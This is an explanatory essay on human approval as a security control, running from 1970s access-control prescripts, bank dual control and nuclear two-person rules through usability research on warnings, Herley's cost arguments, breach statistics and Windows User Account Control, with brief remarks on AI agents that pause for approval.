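# Human approval as a security control, from the weakest-link claim to AI agents

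## What a human approval is meant to do, and how early computer security used it

Human approval is a security control, a measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harmful actions. The machine can carry out an action but waits until a person approves it. A bank's payment system holds a large transfer until a second employee signs it off, and a laptop requires an administrator's password before it installs a program. More recently, the same control has appeared in AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by running commands and sending messages. These agents pause for the user's approval before some steps. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" for a design that depends on a person to carry out or authorize a step.

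An approval gate is the point where the action waits. The approval prompt is the message on the screen, and the reviewer is whoever answers it, such as the laptop's owner, a software developer or a colleague.

An approval gate can do three jobs, and people who disagree about whether approval "works" often have different ones in mind. First, it can stop a harmful action, if the reviewer sees the harm and refuses. Second, it can make someone pause. A person who has to type a database's name before deleting it has a few seconds to notice that it's the wrong database, without involving anyone else. Third, it can record who is responsible. An auditor can later find the employee who signed for a payment, and the employee knows this while signing.

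An approval can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A manager who signs forty expense claims without opening them stops nothing and barely pauses, but the record is complete because every claim has a name on it. If one of the claims is fraudulent, the company knows whom to ask about it. That may deter some people from cheating, but it does little to recover the money.

### Counting what gets through

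Two rates measure a reviewer's mistakes. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer denies. A reviewer can bring the miss rate to zero by refusing every request, or the false refusal rate to zero by approving every request, but it is hard to keep both low at once.

The harm that a gate lets through follows from three numbers:

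harm let through = requests × share harmful × miss rate

Suppose an approval gate handles 10,000 requests a year, 1% of them are harmful, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful ones. Then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 harmful actions go ahead each year. This formula counts a deleted folder the same as an emptied bank account unless someone adds a weight for severity. It also covers only the actions that reach the gate.

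The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't appear in the formula. A rate of about 99% can come from a perfect reviewer or a terrible one. Of those 10,000 requests, 9,900 are harmless, so a perfect reviewer approves exactly 99%. A terrible reviewer who rejects 99 harmless requests for irrelevant reasons and approves all 100 harmful ones approves 9,901 in total, just one more than the perfect reviewer, but allows 100 harmful actions.

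If p is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false refusal rate and m is the miss rate, the approval rate is (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m. When p is tiny, even raising m from zero to one barely changes the approval rate. To measure the miss rate, somebody has to know which requests were harmful, either by planting test requests or by reviewing old ones.

A designer can't change one term of the harm formula and leave the others where they are, because the miss rate depends on the number of requests, how they look and how many of them are harmful. Psychologists have named the main effects.

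Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a stimulus they see repeatedly. People pay less attention to the hundredth identical prompt than to the first, even when they intend to read it, as experiments with software warnings later showed. Approval fatigue is the end state, in which a reviewer who has seen many similar requests approves them without scrutiny.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. An approval prompt with a machine-written note such as "routine update, low risk" can encourage this bias. Even an attentive reviewer can miss the problem by checking only what the note points to.

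Then there is the low-prevalence effect: people miss a target more often when targets are rare. It is familiar from visual search, for instance in screening luggage for weapons, where a searcher who has found nothing for hours tends to give up each search sooner and to need more convincing before calling something a target. At an approval gate this eats into the benefit of making harmful requests rarer. If their share falls from 10% to 1% and the miss rate climbs from 10% to 30% in response, the harm per thousand requests drops from 10 to 3, where plain arithmetic had promised 1. (The figures are invented. The direction isn't.)

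### The prescript of 1975

Computer scientists had a fairly precise idea of the approval gate by 1975. That year, Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* explained how to keep the users of a shared computer out of each other's files. Most of the tutorial concerns rules that a machine can apply on its own. The main example is the access control list. Each file carries a list of the people who may use it, and the system checks the list at each request.

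If only a file's owner can change the list of people who may open it, a company can lose access to its budget when the finance employee who owns the file falls ill. To avoid this, the company lets each department's administrator change any list in the department. The administrator can then add their own name to any of those lists, and nothing in the system prevents this.

Saltzer and Schroeder noticed that institutions outside computing had long dealt with this. A savings bank manager could authorize a withdrawal for a customer who had lost the passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. Police may search a house with a warrant. In some organizations, a manager may open an employee's locked filing cabinet after getting the key from a security office, which logs the visit. In each case the person has the authority, but using it takes an extra step that other people can see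 or refuse.

They called the computer version of that extra step a prescript, a rule to follow before access, meant to discourage abuse by "introducing an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". When somebody tries to change an access control list, the system checks, as always, whether that person has the authority. If so, it reads one more field in the record, the prescript, and the value there triggers one of five actions. The last column of the table sorts these actions by the jobs described above.

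| What happens to the change | Saltzer and Schroeder's label | Job of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| It goes through at once | No action | None |
| It goes through, and the system logs who made it | "Audit trail" | Recording |
| It waits one day | "Cooling-off" period | Pausing |
| It waits until another user attempts the same change | "Buddy" system | Stopping |
| It waits for a signal from one designated person | "Court order" | Stopping |

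The machine checks each request first, and only requests that pass reach a human. The requester is therefore someone the system already trusts with this power, and the prescript exists because that trust alone shouldn't be enough.

The "buddy" rule requires the second person to work out what the change should be and attempt it themselves, rather than just approve the first person's version. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a system that the researchers Potter, Bellovin and Nieh later built on this principle. Two administrators work on cloned copies of a machine, and the system accepts a change only if both have made it. The researchers asked users to plant a back door, without telling them what kind. No two users came up with the same one, so the system caught all of the back doors. Pedersen points out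 that two administrators working together would defeat the system. It also doubles the work, and a busy office seems unlikely to run every change that way.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody had developed the prescript very far in existing or proposed systems, and that their version could model only a small range of policies.

Their tutorial is better known for its eight design principles, several of which bear directly on approval. One of these, separation of privilege, holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. They credit this observation to Roger Needham in 1973. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. Similarly, if two reviewers must both approve a request, each misses 20% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. Adding the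 second reviewer also increases false refusals. If each reviewer wrongly turns down 5% of harmless requests, the pair will block nearly 10%. But if the second reviewer signs because the first one has, the pair misses about 20% of harmful requests, the same as one reviewer alone, and takes twice the time.

Fail-safe defaults, another of the eight, means that the system refuses access unless something specifically permits it. The reasoning is that people quickly notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but in normal use they may not notice one that wrongly allows it. This applies at least as well to human reviewers. A colleague whose harmless request is blocked will soon complain, while a harmful request that was approved may never be discovered. The feedback reviewers get therefore mostly pushes them towards approving requests.

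Psychological acceptability is the principle hardest to reconcile with the prescript. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy to use that people "routinely and automatically" apply it correctly, and to match the user's own picture of what needs protecting. That is right for a password or a file permission, but a prescript is meant to get a person's judgment, and someone who answers it automatically isn't giving one. The conflict would rarely have come up in their own example, where the prescript is triggered when someone changes an access list, which happens much less often than opening a file. They did mention that a prescript could be attached to every access instead.

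### Two keys in banks and missile silos

Pedersen found the two-person rule in use in 1855, a century before the Cold War, to which people tend to date it. A British railway company was sending gold from London towards Paris in safes that had two locks with different keys, and it kept the keys off the train. Thieves still took the gold, with help from railway employees, and one of the keys was in an unlocked cupboard. Pedersen concludes that the locks worked and blames the administration around them.

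Bankers call the arrangement dual control. The standard example is the safe-deposit box, which opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key. By 1914 a safe-deposit company in Illinois could tell the courts that its ordinary practice was to open a box only by "the joint act of the customer and the Company". The purpose was to limit liability as much as to prevent theft. If a customer swears that a necklace has vanished, the company wants to be able to show that no employee could have reached it alone. That is the recording job more than the stopping job. Modern banks extend the idea from vaults to paperwork under the name segregation of duties. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, applies the term where a transaction requires two or more people, so that one can verify that the other's work was properly authorized and recorded.

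The best evidence of how dual control decays comes from a 1904 report by a committee of the American Bankers' Association. Its members complained of seeing attendants take out and replace safe-deposit boxes while "handling both keys", at times with the customer out of sight. They blamed excessive courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. No attacker was involved. The arrangement still looked like dual control, with two keys and two locks, but one person was turning both keys. The committee recommended keeping no key to a box after renting it out, putting boxes back only in front of the customer, and having two people present when the vault was opened and closed.

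The two-person rule for nuclear weapons dates from the late 1950s, when civilian officials in the United States were trying to reduce the chance of unauthorized use, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. In a 1962 paper, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that coded locks on the weapons should guard against "actions by an individual psychotic", forcible seizure, and use by American or allied troops in the heat of a crisis. Pedersen quotes this paper and a later Sandia account of how crews set the codes, in which one man entered half of the code and another man entered the other half. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) explains that a launch from a missile silo takes two keys, and that the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

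Most of the rule's daily use is in maintenance, storage and transport rather than launching. In this work, according to the US Air Force (2020), the second person is there to minimize and detect chances for "a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Each team member must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong step promptly, and act at once to stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team. Anyone who doesn't qualify may enter the area only under the escort of two people who do, and the escorts must be able to recognize a wrong move by the visitor.

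So a bystander who can't tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one doesn't count as the second person, however attentive they are. Many people who click "Allow" on a computer screen wouldn't meet that standard.

In 1987 the submarine service still had no coded locks on its missiles and relied instead on the number of people involved in a launch. According to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen summarizes, the whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived, and two teams of officers verified it. The teams deliberately excluded the commanding officer, the weapons officers and the navigator, who would be busy carrying out the order.

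Two-person control protects against one person acting alone, whether that person is malicious, mistaken or mentally unstable. It does not protect against someone who coerces both keyholders. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an insider told the gang which two guards each held part of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened both. In Belfast in 2004, robbers took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials who held vault keys, and stole £26.5 million.

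It also offers little protection against boredom. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that repetitive daily handling of nuclear weapons can make people less vigilant about safety procedures. In one of the American misconduct cases reported in 2013, an officer was asleep on duty with a door open, against the rules.

### Clark and Wilson on separation of duty

Military computer security in the early 1980s was largely about secrecy, or who may read what. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of commercial and military security policies, arguing that most businesses have secrets but need accurate records above all. *Commercial Security*, a summary on Cambridge University's site, explains that stock lists and ledgers describe physical things, so somebody can check them by counting the crates or the cash. According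 to lecture slides from Purdue University's *Access Control* course, no user, not even an authorized one, may alter the data in a way that loses the company's assets.

The main human safeguard in their account is separation of duty, under which nobody may carry out a whole sequence of steps alone. In a purchase, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records what arrives at the warehouse, and a third authorizes the payment. If the first employee invents an order from a friend's company, no goods arrive, and the warehouse record won't match the invoice.

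This arrangement is cleverer than a request for approval because the warehouse clerk only has to report how many crates came off the lorry. A clerk asked whether the purchase was legitimate couldn't answer, and would soon learn to approve purchases without checking. Here the check is a by-product of ordinary work, and nobody has to be suspicious. Like any two-key system, it fails if all three people collude.

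By late October 1987, government and professional bodies had convened a workshop in Massachusetts in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a product that many companies were already using to protect financial transactions. They found that it implemented separation of duty in a sensible, well-defined way but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a "dynamic" policy that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria couldn't express by themselves. In a dynamic policy, the restriction depends on what has already happened. The same clerk may enter one payment and approve another, but may never do both for the same payment. Many offices work this way because they don't have enough staff to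 give everyone a single fixed role.

### The trusted path

The criteria were the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Defense Department used to grade the security of computer systems. The department first published them in August 1983 and adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*. They contain an idea that every approval prompt depends on.

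Any program that can draw on the screen can imitate a login prompt and capture the password a user types into it. It can also fake a message such as "The system needs your permission to continue". A program that can fake keystrokes may be able to answer a genuine prompt in the user's place. An approval is useful only if the person and the system are really communicating with each other.

The criteria addressed this with the trusted path, a direct connection between the person at the terminal and the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce security. Other software must not be able to imitate this connection. A system at class B2, one of the higher grades, had to provide a trusted path for logging in, and only the user could open it. At B3, the next grade up, the path had to cover every occasion when the user needed to be sure of the connection, such as a change in security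 level. Either the user or the trusted computing base could open it, and it had to be unmistakably different from every other channel. Some versions of Windows use a descendant of the trusted path, in which users press Ctrl-Alt-Delete before logging in because ordinary programs can't intercept that combination.

The B3 rules also included a smaller approval gate of a different kind. Administrators had to take a distinct step to assume the role of security administrator before they could use its powers. No second person had to approve the step, so it couldn't stop anyone, but it forced a pause and the system recorded it.

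A trusted path guarantees the identity of the two parties. It does not ensure that the message is clear or that the person reading it understands what will happen after they agree, so they can still approve an authentic prompt without thinking.

### What the early gates had in common

Most of these gates required human approval only rarely. A bank opens its vault in the morning and shuts it at night. Saltzer and Schroeder's prescript applied to changes in authority, while the computer handled everyday reading and writing of files. The lapses came in the exceptions, where the work was routine. Attendants who fetched boxes for customers all day ended up with both keys, and the officer who fell asleep was on a monotonous shift. Two anecdotes a century apart are not a measurement, but they are consistent with habituation.

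The approver was also independent of the requester. According to a study that Pedersen cites, casinos require people from different parts of the organization to agree on a count of money, and a member of the state's gaming commission often watches too. By contrast, when a dialog box shows "Are you sure you want to delete this file?", the person who answers is the one who just gave the command. The box can make that person pause, but it doesn't add anyone else's judgment.

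The approver also had information the machine lacked. The warehouse clerk had seen the crates, the judge had heard the case for a warrant, and the second technician could see which switch a colleague was reaching for. This may be the most important of the conditions, because if the machine already had every relevant fact, a rule could decide the matter without a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's system used rules for whatever rules could settle and left people to judge the need for access, which isn't written on any list. Someone who spends an afternoon approving an AI agent's commands is independent of the agent, but the requests are frequent, and the agent may well have more information about the commands than the person does.

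## The claim that humans are the weakest link, and the case against it

The bank vault, the prescript and the missile silo all depended on the idea that an extra person makes a system safer. Around 2000, the best-known writers on computer security were telling the public nearly the opposite. They made the weakest-link claim, that security fails because of people more than technology. If that is right, an approval gate leaves the final decision to the least reliable part of the system.

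### How the claim spread

The weakest-link metaphor wasn't always about people. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) listed a "weakest link property" among the reasons security is hard to design for. They meant that a networked computer is only as secure as its weakest component, since an attacker can get in by exploiting a single error.

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, applied the phrase to people. *The Human Factor*, a chapter of his book *Secrets and Lies* (2000), opens with a thought experiment in which the cryptography, hardware, software and network are all secure. The system still has to deal with its users, which Schneier considered the biggest risk of all. People, he wrote, "often represent the weakest link in the security chain". In his newsletter that October, Schneier (2000) wrote, "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people."

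Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who had spent nearly five years in jail, described his methods to a US Senate panel in 2000. He began by deceiving somebody over the phone, and this worked so well that "I rarely had to go towards a technical attack", according to testimony quoted in the magazine CFO. Getting access by manipulating people instead of machines is called social engineering. In October 2002, Mitnick and William Simon published *The Art of Deception*. Its first chapter, "Security's Weakest Link", describes a company with the best technology, well-trained staff and hired guards as "still totally vulnerable".

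By June 2004, the claim that humans are the weakest link was familiar in the security industry. *Humans Still Weakest Security Link* (Mark, 2004), a report from a conference held by the research firm Gartner, called it "a staple of any IT security gathering". Gartner's Rich Mogull told the audience that when he visited clients, he put his visitor's pass in his pocket and walked around, and that someone asked about it perhaps one time in ten.

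Most of this evidence was personal experience. Mitnick was by most accounts better at tricking people than at computing, so he would probably have found people the easier target however secure the software was. His book adds no cases that a reader could check. He told his anecdotes as fiction because the terms of his release barred him from selling his own story until 2010, as Simson Garfinkel explained in CSO Magazine's *Anti-Social Engineering* (2002).

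### The cheapest way in

The claim is much harder to dismiss when read as a statement about attackers' costs. An attacker with several ways into a system will take the cheapest, so the cost of that route limits how well the system is protected. In an invented example, breaking a company's encryption costs $10 million, finding a new flaw in its software costs $200,000, and talking an employee out of a password costs $500. An attacker can get in for $500, and doubling the strength of the encryption would not change that.

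On this reading, people can become the weakest link without getting worse at security, just because engineers have strengthened everything else. They can also stop being the weakest link if software flaws become easy to find.

Training is one way to raise the $500, but Schneier (2013), in *Security Awareness Training*, doubted that training could raise the figure enough. He contrasted it with HIV prevention, where changing the behavior of half the population does a lot of good. If four-fifths of a company's employees learn to avoid suspicious links, the remaining fifth still click on them, and an attacker may need only one click.

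Garfinkel accepted that people were the weak point but thought Mitnick had played down the alternative, which is to limit what a deceived employee can give away. Teaching a shop clerk not to read out customers' card numbers over the phone is worthwhile, but it is better if the clerk's screen never shows the full number, because then even a clerk who is fooled can't reveal it. Some companies had already done this.

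This also weakens Schneier's argument about the remaining fifth, because one employee's mistake is enough to let an attacker in only if the company has built systems that allow it.

### Three studies of people failing at security

Two of the main replies to the weakest-link claim were published before Schneier's book. Both accepted that users made dangerous mistakes but disputed the cause.

Whitten and Tygar tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with an attractive interface by the standards of the time. They recruited twelve people who were experienced with email but new to cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted message. Participants had the manuals and 90 minutes.

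Only four of the twelve managed it. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. In this kind of cryptography, everyone has a public key, which others use to lock messages to that person, and a private key, which opens them. The most common error, made by seven participants, was to lock messages with their own public keys instead of their colleagues', so the colleagues couldn't open them. The program's pictures of keys and padlocks did nothing to correct the expectation that the same key locks and unlocks, as an ordinary door key does.

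Twelve people are too few to give a precise success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the failures, because the participants were educated adults who were trying and had far more time than anyone would normally spend on one email.

Whitten and Tygar also described two difficulties that apply to approval prompts. The first is that security is usually a secondary goal. People sit down to send email or download software, which is a reason to expect hurried answers. The second is that the correct setting is whatever the user "really wants". Only the user knows that, which is a reason to ask people at all, but it also means the software can't do much to catch their mistakes.

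In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied passwords at work. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so the true share among respondents could be anything from 50% to 100%.

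According to the interviews, companies made employees keep many passwords and change them often, so employees who couldn't remember them wrote them down or chose easy ones. The rules therefore made passwords less secure. Security staff blamed the results on careless users and introduced stricter rules. They also told users very little about real threats because they believed secrecy was safer, so users had to guess what an attacker would want.

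The technology company insisted on individual passwords partly to record who was responsible for which actions. Most users hadn't realized that anyone might trace their actions to them. The only one who had said in an interview that they used other people's passwords for certain transactions, because "if there's any problem, they get it in the neck, not you".

Adams and Sasse also found that employees at the construction company, where physical security was poor and the threats were visible, took excellent care of their own passwords. This is evidence against the idea that users are careless by nature, although it comes from interviews at a single company.

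Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001), in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, took on the slogan by name. They quote a blunter line from Schneier than the one above, without the "often", and object that the label puts the blame on users. They compare it to the habit of blaming "human error" for accidents, which in their view held back the design of safety-critical systems until the late 1980s. Their evidence came from four studies:

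- questionnaires from 144 employees of BT, the British telecoms company
- six months of records from BT's password helpdesk
- interviews with 17 people, ten of them at BT
- login records from 32 students using a coursework website

The BT employees had an average of 16 passwords each. BT's security staff blamed the growing number of password resets on a few "repeat offenders", defined as people who needed six or more resets a month. The helpdesk records showed that 91.7% of resets came from everyone else, which refutes that explanation. Sasse and colleagues concluded that more than 90% of users couldn't cope with passwords. That doesn't follow, because 91.7% is a share of resets, not users, and a minority of ordinary users could have accounted for all of those resets.

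They also found that people who failed to log in had rarely forgotten everything. These users usually remembered most of the password, or remembered one for a different system. Human memory blurs similar items together, but the login screen accepts only the exact password.

Sasse and colleagues also addressed attacks like Mitnick's phone calls. In one of their examples, an attacker rings an employee, claims to be from IT support and asks for a password. The employee gives it because the company has set up its computers so that the real IT support staff often ring and ask for passwords. Mitnick would count this as a human failure, and it is one, but the company had trained its employees to agree to that request and then relied on them to recognize the one time they should refuse.

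None of these people were working at an approval gate, so the studies don't measure how well people approve requests. But the idea of an enabling task still applies. Sasse and colleagues use the term for a step that people must complete before they can get on with their real work. People who can't see the point of the step look for ways to avoid it. An approval prompt is an enabling task, and the quickest way to get past it is to click "Allow".

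### Cranor's framework

These studies concern particular products and rules. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method meant to apply to any system that depends on a person. She adapted a model from research on warning labels that traces a message from its sending to the person's response, if there is one. Failure can occur at any stage, and each stage needs a different fix. One of her two worked examples is the warning that a browser shows for a suspected phishing site, a fake page built to steal passwords.

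The first stage is the communication. Cranor places messages on a scale from passive, like an icon that changes color, to active, where the user can't continue without responding. An approval prompt is at the active end. The right place on the scale depends on how severe the hazard is, how often it comes up and whether the user can do anything about it. Frequent active warnings about small risks may lead people to ignore similar warnings about large ones. Competing messages can also get in the way, as can an attacker who imitates or covers the warning, which is the problem the trusted path addressed.

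The next stage is attention, which habituation weakens. The person has to notice the message and focus on it long enough to take it in. At the time, Internet Explorer had both an active phishing warning, which replaced the suspicious page, and a passive one, which appeared a few seconds after the page loaded. If the user had already begun typing into the page, the passive warning vanished, often before the user had seen it.

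At the comprehension stage, the person has to understand the message and know what to do about it. Some users took Internet Explorer's warning for a routine error like "page not found". Others understood the words but wrongly assumed that the email linking to the website was genuine and that the website was having temporary trouble, so they went back and clicked the link again.

Intention covers whether the person believes the warning and cares enough to act on it. Past false alarms and the wish to get on with the task both weaken it. Most people who read the phishing warnings meant to obey them. One of the others explained that the browser still offered a way through to the site, so "I figured it couldn't be that bad". This should worry designers of approval prompts, because an "Allow" button also suggests that allowing is reasonable.

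Capability is whether the person can do what the message requires. Closing a browser window is easy, so the phishing warning mostly passes this stage. Cranor's other example, a company's password policy, fails at this stage because people can't memorize dozens of random strings even if they want to.

The last stage is behavior. People who intend the right action can still press the wrong button or skip a step, and they may not be able to tell whether their action worked. The users who kept clicking the link in the email were making a mistake, but the browser kept blocking the page, so they never reached the fake site. Cranor says the active warnings tend to "fail safely".

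She describes her framework as a checklist. She deliberately left the relations between its parts vague and named testing its usefulness as future work. It doesn't predict how many people a given warning will stop. But a designer who uses it has to say at which stage an error happened, so "human error" alone is not a satisfactory answer.

### Remove the person first, then support them

Before any of this analysis, Cranor wants the designer to list every task in which security depends on a person and try to automate it. Early anti-virus programs asked users what to do about each virus they found. Later ones repaired or quarantined the file without asking, so users who knew nothing about viruses no longer had to decide. She turns to clearer messages, easier steps and training only for the tasks that remain.

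Cranor's test for whether to keep the person is whether the expected users know something that lets them decide better than the developer could with a rule or a default setting. The warehouse clerk who had counted the crates would pass that test, but a typical user looking at a phishing warning probably wouldn't. Cranor suggests that if the detection software rarely raised false alarms, browsers should block suspicious sites without letting users override the block. Browser makers believed at the time that they had to offer an override.

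The designer can also revisit this choice. If a designer rejects an automatic tool because it makes mistakes, then discovers that people make more, Cranor advises reconsidering the tool. In the terms used here, the designer should compare the tool's miss rate and false refusal rate with the reviewer's actual rates, not those of an ideal reviewer who reads everything.

Automation still relies on some human judgment. When an anti-virus program quarantines a file, it applies a decision its developers made months earlier, with more expertise than the user but less knowledge of that particular file. This works well for viruses, which look much the same on every computer, but much less well for a question like "did you mean to send this money?"

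### Herley's arithmetic

Cranor treats weak motivation as something a designer should try to repair. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thought that the users might have a point. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often economically rational. Everybody pays for the advice in time, day after day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. For the whole population, advice is worth following only if

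cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × harm to a victim

with all of these measured per person over the same period. Herley takes an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim ten hours. Spread over everyone, the loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

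He then applied this to the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He assumed 180 million American adults were online and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them is worth $15.9 billion a year. He estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and if each spent ten hours clearing up, that came to another $96 million. So even if spending a minute a day inspecting addresses stopped all phishing, users would spend about $100 worth of time for each dollar saved. American banks also generally refunded stolen money, so users had even less reason to inspect addresses.

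Certificate errors, the warnings browsers show when they can't confirm a site's identity, came out worse. Phishing sites of the time hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning, while legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured certificates did. Herley knew of "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm" by one of these warnings. That lack of evidence shows less than it seems to, because someone who heeds a warning and leaves can't know what would have happened. But if nearly all the warnings a person sees are false alarms, clicking through them is sensible rather than lazy.

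The same calculation works for an approval gate. In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 requests a year are harmful, and the reviewer catches 80 of those 100. At ten seconds each, the reviews take about 28 hours a year. The gate saves time overall if each harmful action it stops would have taken more than about 21 minutes to fix, which is a low threshold. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful and the catch rate stayed the same, that action would have to take more than about 35 hours to fix. A gate on payments or database deletions might still meet that threshold, but one on routine file changes probably won't.

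Herley's argument has two weaknesses. He treats the attack rate as fixed, when it may be low partly because some people do check, and attackers would presumably send more fake links if nobody did. He also compares costs and benefits across home users, whose losses are mostly small. At work, the employer bears the loss from a breach, so checks can be worthwhile for the company even if the individual employee has little reason to do them carefully. A hypothetical company with 1,000 staff who each spend a minute per working day on checks, at $50 an hour, pays roughly $190,000 a year. That would be worth it if it prevented one $2 million breach every ten years.

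Herley wanted the people who write security advice to start taking users' time into account, drop advice that no longer helps, and say which items matter most. He added a note that he wasn't telling people to ignore security advice.

### What the breach statistics count

Supporters of the weakest-link claim now usually cite the share of breaches that involved a "human element", which Verizon, the American telecoms company, reports each year after analyzing thousands of breaches. The latest figure is 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), up from about 60% in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The new edition covers breaches that took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) counts more than 22,000 confirmed cases.

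The security company Mimecast points out that the figure combines several different problems. The breakdown for 2025, which DomainTools (2025) reproduced, shows which ones.

| Part of the "human element", 2025 | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Credential abuse (an attacker logs in with someone's password) | 32% |
| Social actions (an attacker deceives someone) | 23% |
| Errors | 14% |
| Malware interaction (someone opens or runs malicious software) | 7% |

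The parts add up to 76%, more than the total, because one breach can count toward several of them. Since the 2024 edition, when the figure was 68%, Verizon has left out employees who steal data on purpose, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024).

Deception, which Mitnick and Schneier were warning about, accounts for less than a quarter of breaches. Stolen passwords account for the largest share, and the owner of a stolen password may have done nothing wrong at the time. Another company may have lost the password in an earlier breach. The owner shouldn't have reused it, but the system also let a stranger in with only a password. Verizon's total includes the breach whether the owner or the system is to blame.

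Involvement is an easy standard to meet. If Verizon reported a "technology element" the same way, it would be close to 100%, since practically all of these breaches involve a computer that did something it shouldn't have. The boundaries of the human element are also debatable. If an administrator leaves a known software flaw unrepaired for months, a person is involved, but none of the four parts obviously covers an attack through that flaw.

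The figure also leaves out how many attacks failed. A company's staff might receive 10,000 phishing emails in a year and fall for ten, while attackers try to exploit its server 20 times and succeed five times. If each success is a breach, people were involved in 10 of the 15, or two-thirds, even though they stopped 99.9% of the attacks that reached them and the server stopped 75%. Those rates don't settle which was weaker either, because emails cost almost nothing to send, and phishing might still be the attacker's cheapest route. To compare them, we would need to know what each route costs the attacker, which a count of breaches doesn't include.

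The easiest way for attackers to break in may be changing. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), software flaws are the most common entry point, at 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords. The company's summary describes hackers as turning from "tricking people to exploiting systems". Stolen passwords fell to 13%, although Security Point Break attributes part of the drop to a change in Verizon's method. The share of breaches involving a human element rose slightly in the same year. Both can be true because an attacker can enter through a software flaw and use somebody's password later.

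### "The strongest link"

Some security professionals also call people the strongest link. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*, Amanda Finch, who ran a British professional body for the field, described people as both the strongest and the weakest link. In 2017 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises organizations on computer security, adopted the phrase "the strongest link". Its position, close to that of Adams and Sasse, is that an organization should fix any security rule that staff have to break to get their work done. People also notice things that no one has programmed a machine to look for. Cranor's example is an email attachment that is suspicious only to someone who knows the context.

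Calling people the strongest link shows a better attitude towards staff than calling them the weakest, but the metaphor doesn't work because the strongest link in a chain adds nothing to the chain's strength. People can make a system safer only if they act as something other than a link.

At some approval gates, a person reviews whatever an automatic check has passed. The reviewer acts as the second key that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and can catch some of what the check missed. A reviewer who approved everything would make the system no weaker than it would be without one, unless its designers had allowed riskier actions because they expected someone to be watching.

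An override reverses the arrangement by letting a person allow what software has blocked. When a browser blocks a suspected phishing site and offers a button to continue, the user can reach a harmless site that the browser blocked by mistake, but can also open a real phishing site that it had correctly blocked.

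## What experiments showed about confirmation dialogs and warnings, 2000 to 2018

The argument over the weakest link drew mostly on passwords and phone calls. Windows Vista, released in early 2007, put an approval prompt on home and office computers worldwide, and Microsoft collected data on how people answered it. Researchers also tested warnings in laboratories, browsers and eventually brain scanners. People responded badly to warnings in most laboratory studies but surprisingly well in the largest field study.

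### User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC) is the part of Windows that asks for permission before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft built it because most people used accounts with more rights than they needed. *User Account Control* (2008), a post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reports that about 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Every program run from such an account had the same rights, including any malicious one. Software developers, including Microsoft, had come to rely on their programs having these rights. On Windows XP, a user needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone (Russinovich, *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, 2009).

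Vista gave administrators two sets of rights when they logged in, and ran their programs with the weaker set. If a program needed the stronger set, Windows dimmed the desktop and showed a prompt with the program's name and publisher. Installing software, turning off the firewall and opening the list of hardware devices all triggered the prompt. Like the trusted path of the 1980s, the dimmed screen was closed to ordinary programs, so they couldn't fake the prompt or cover part of it.

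An administrator could approve with one click. Someone with a standard account needed an administrator's password, so a parent could review a child's request. But on most home computers, the person who answered the prompt had just started the installation themselves. One user complained to Microsoft about the constant questions over "what I just told the computer to do".

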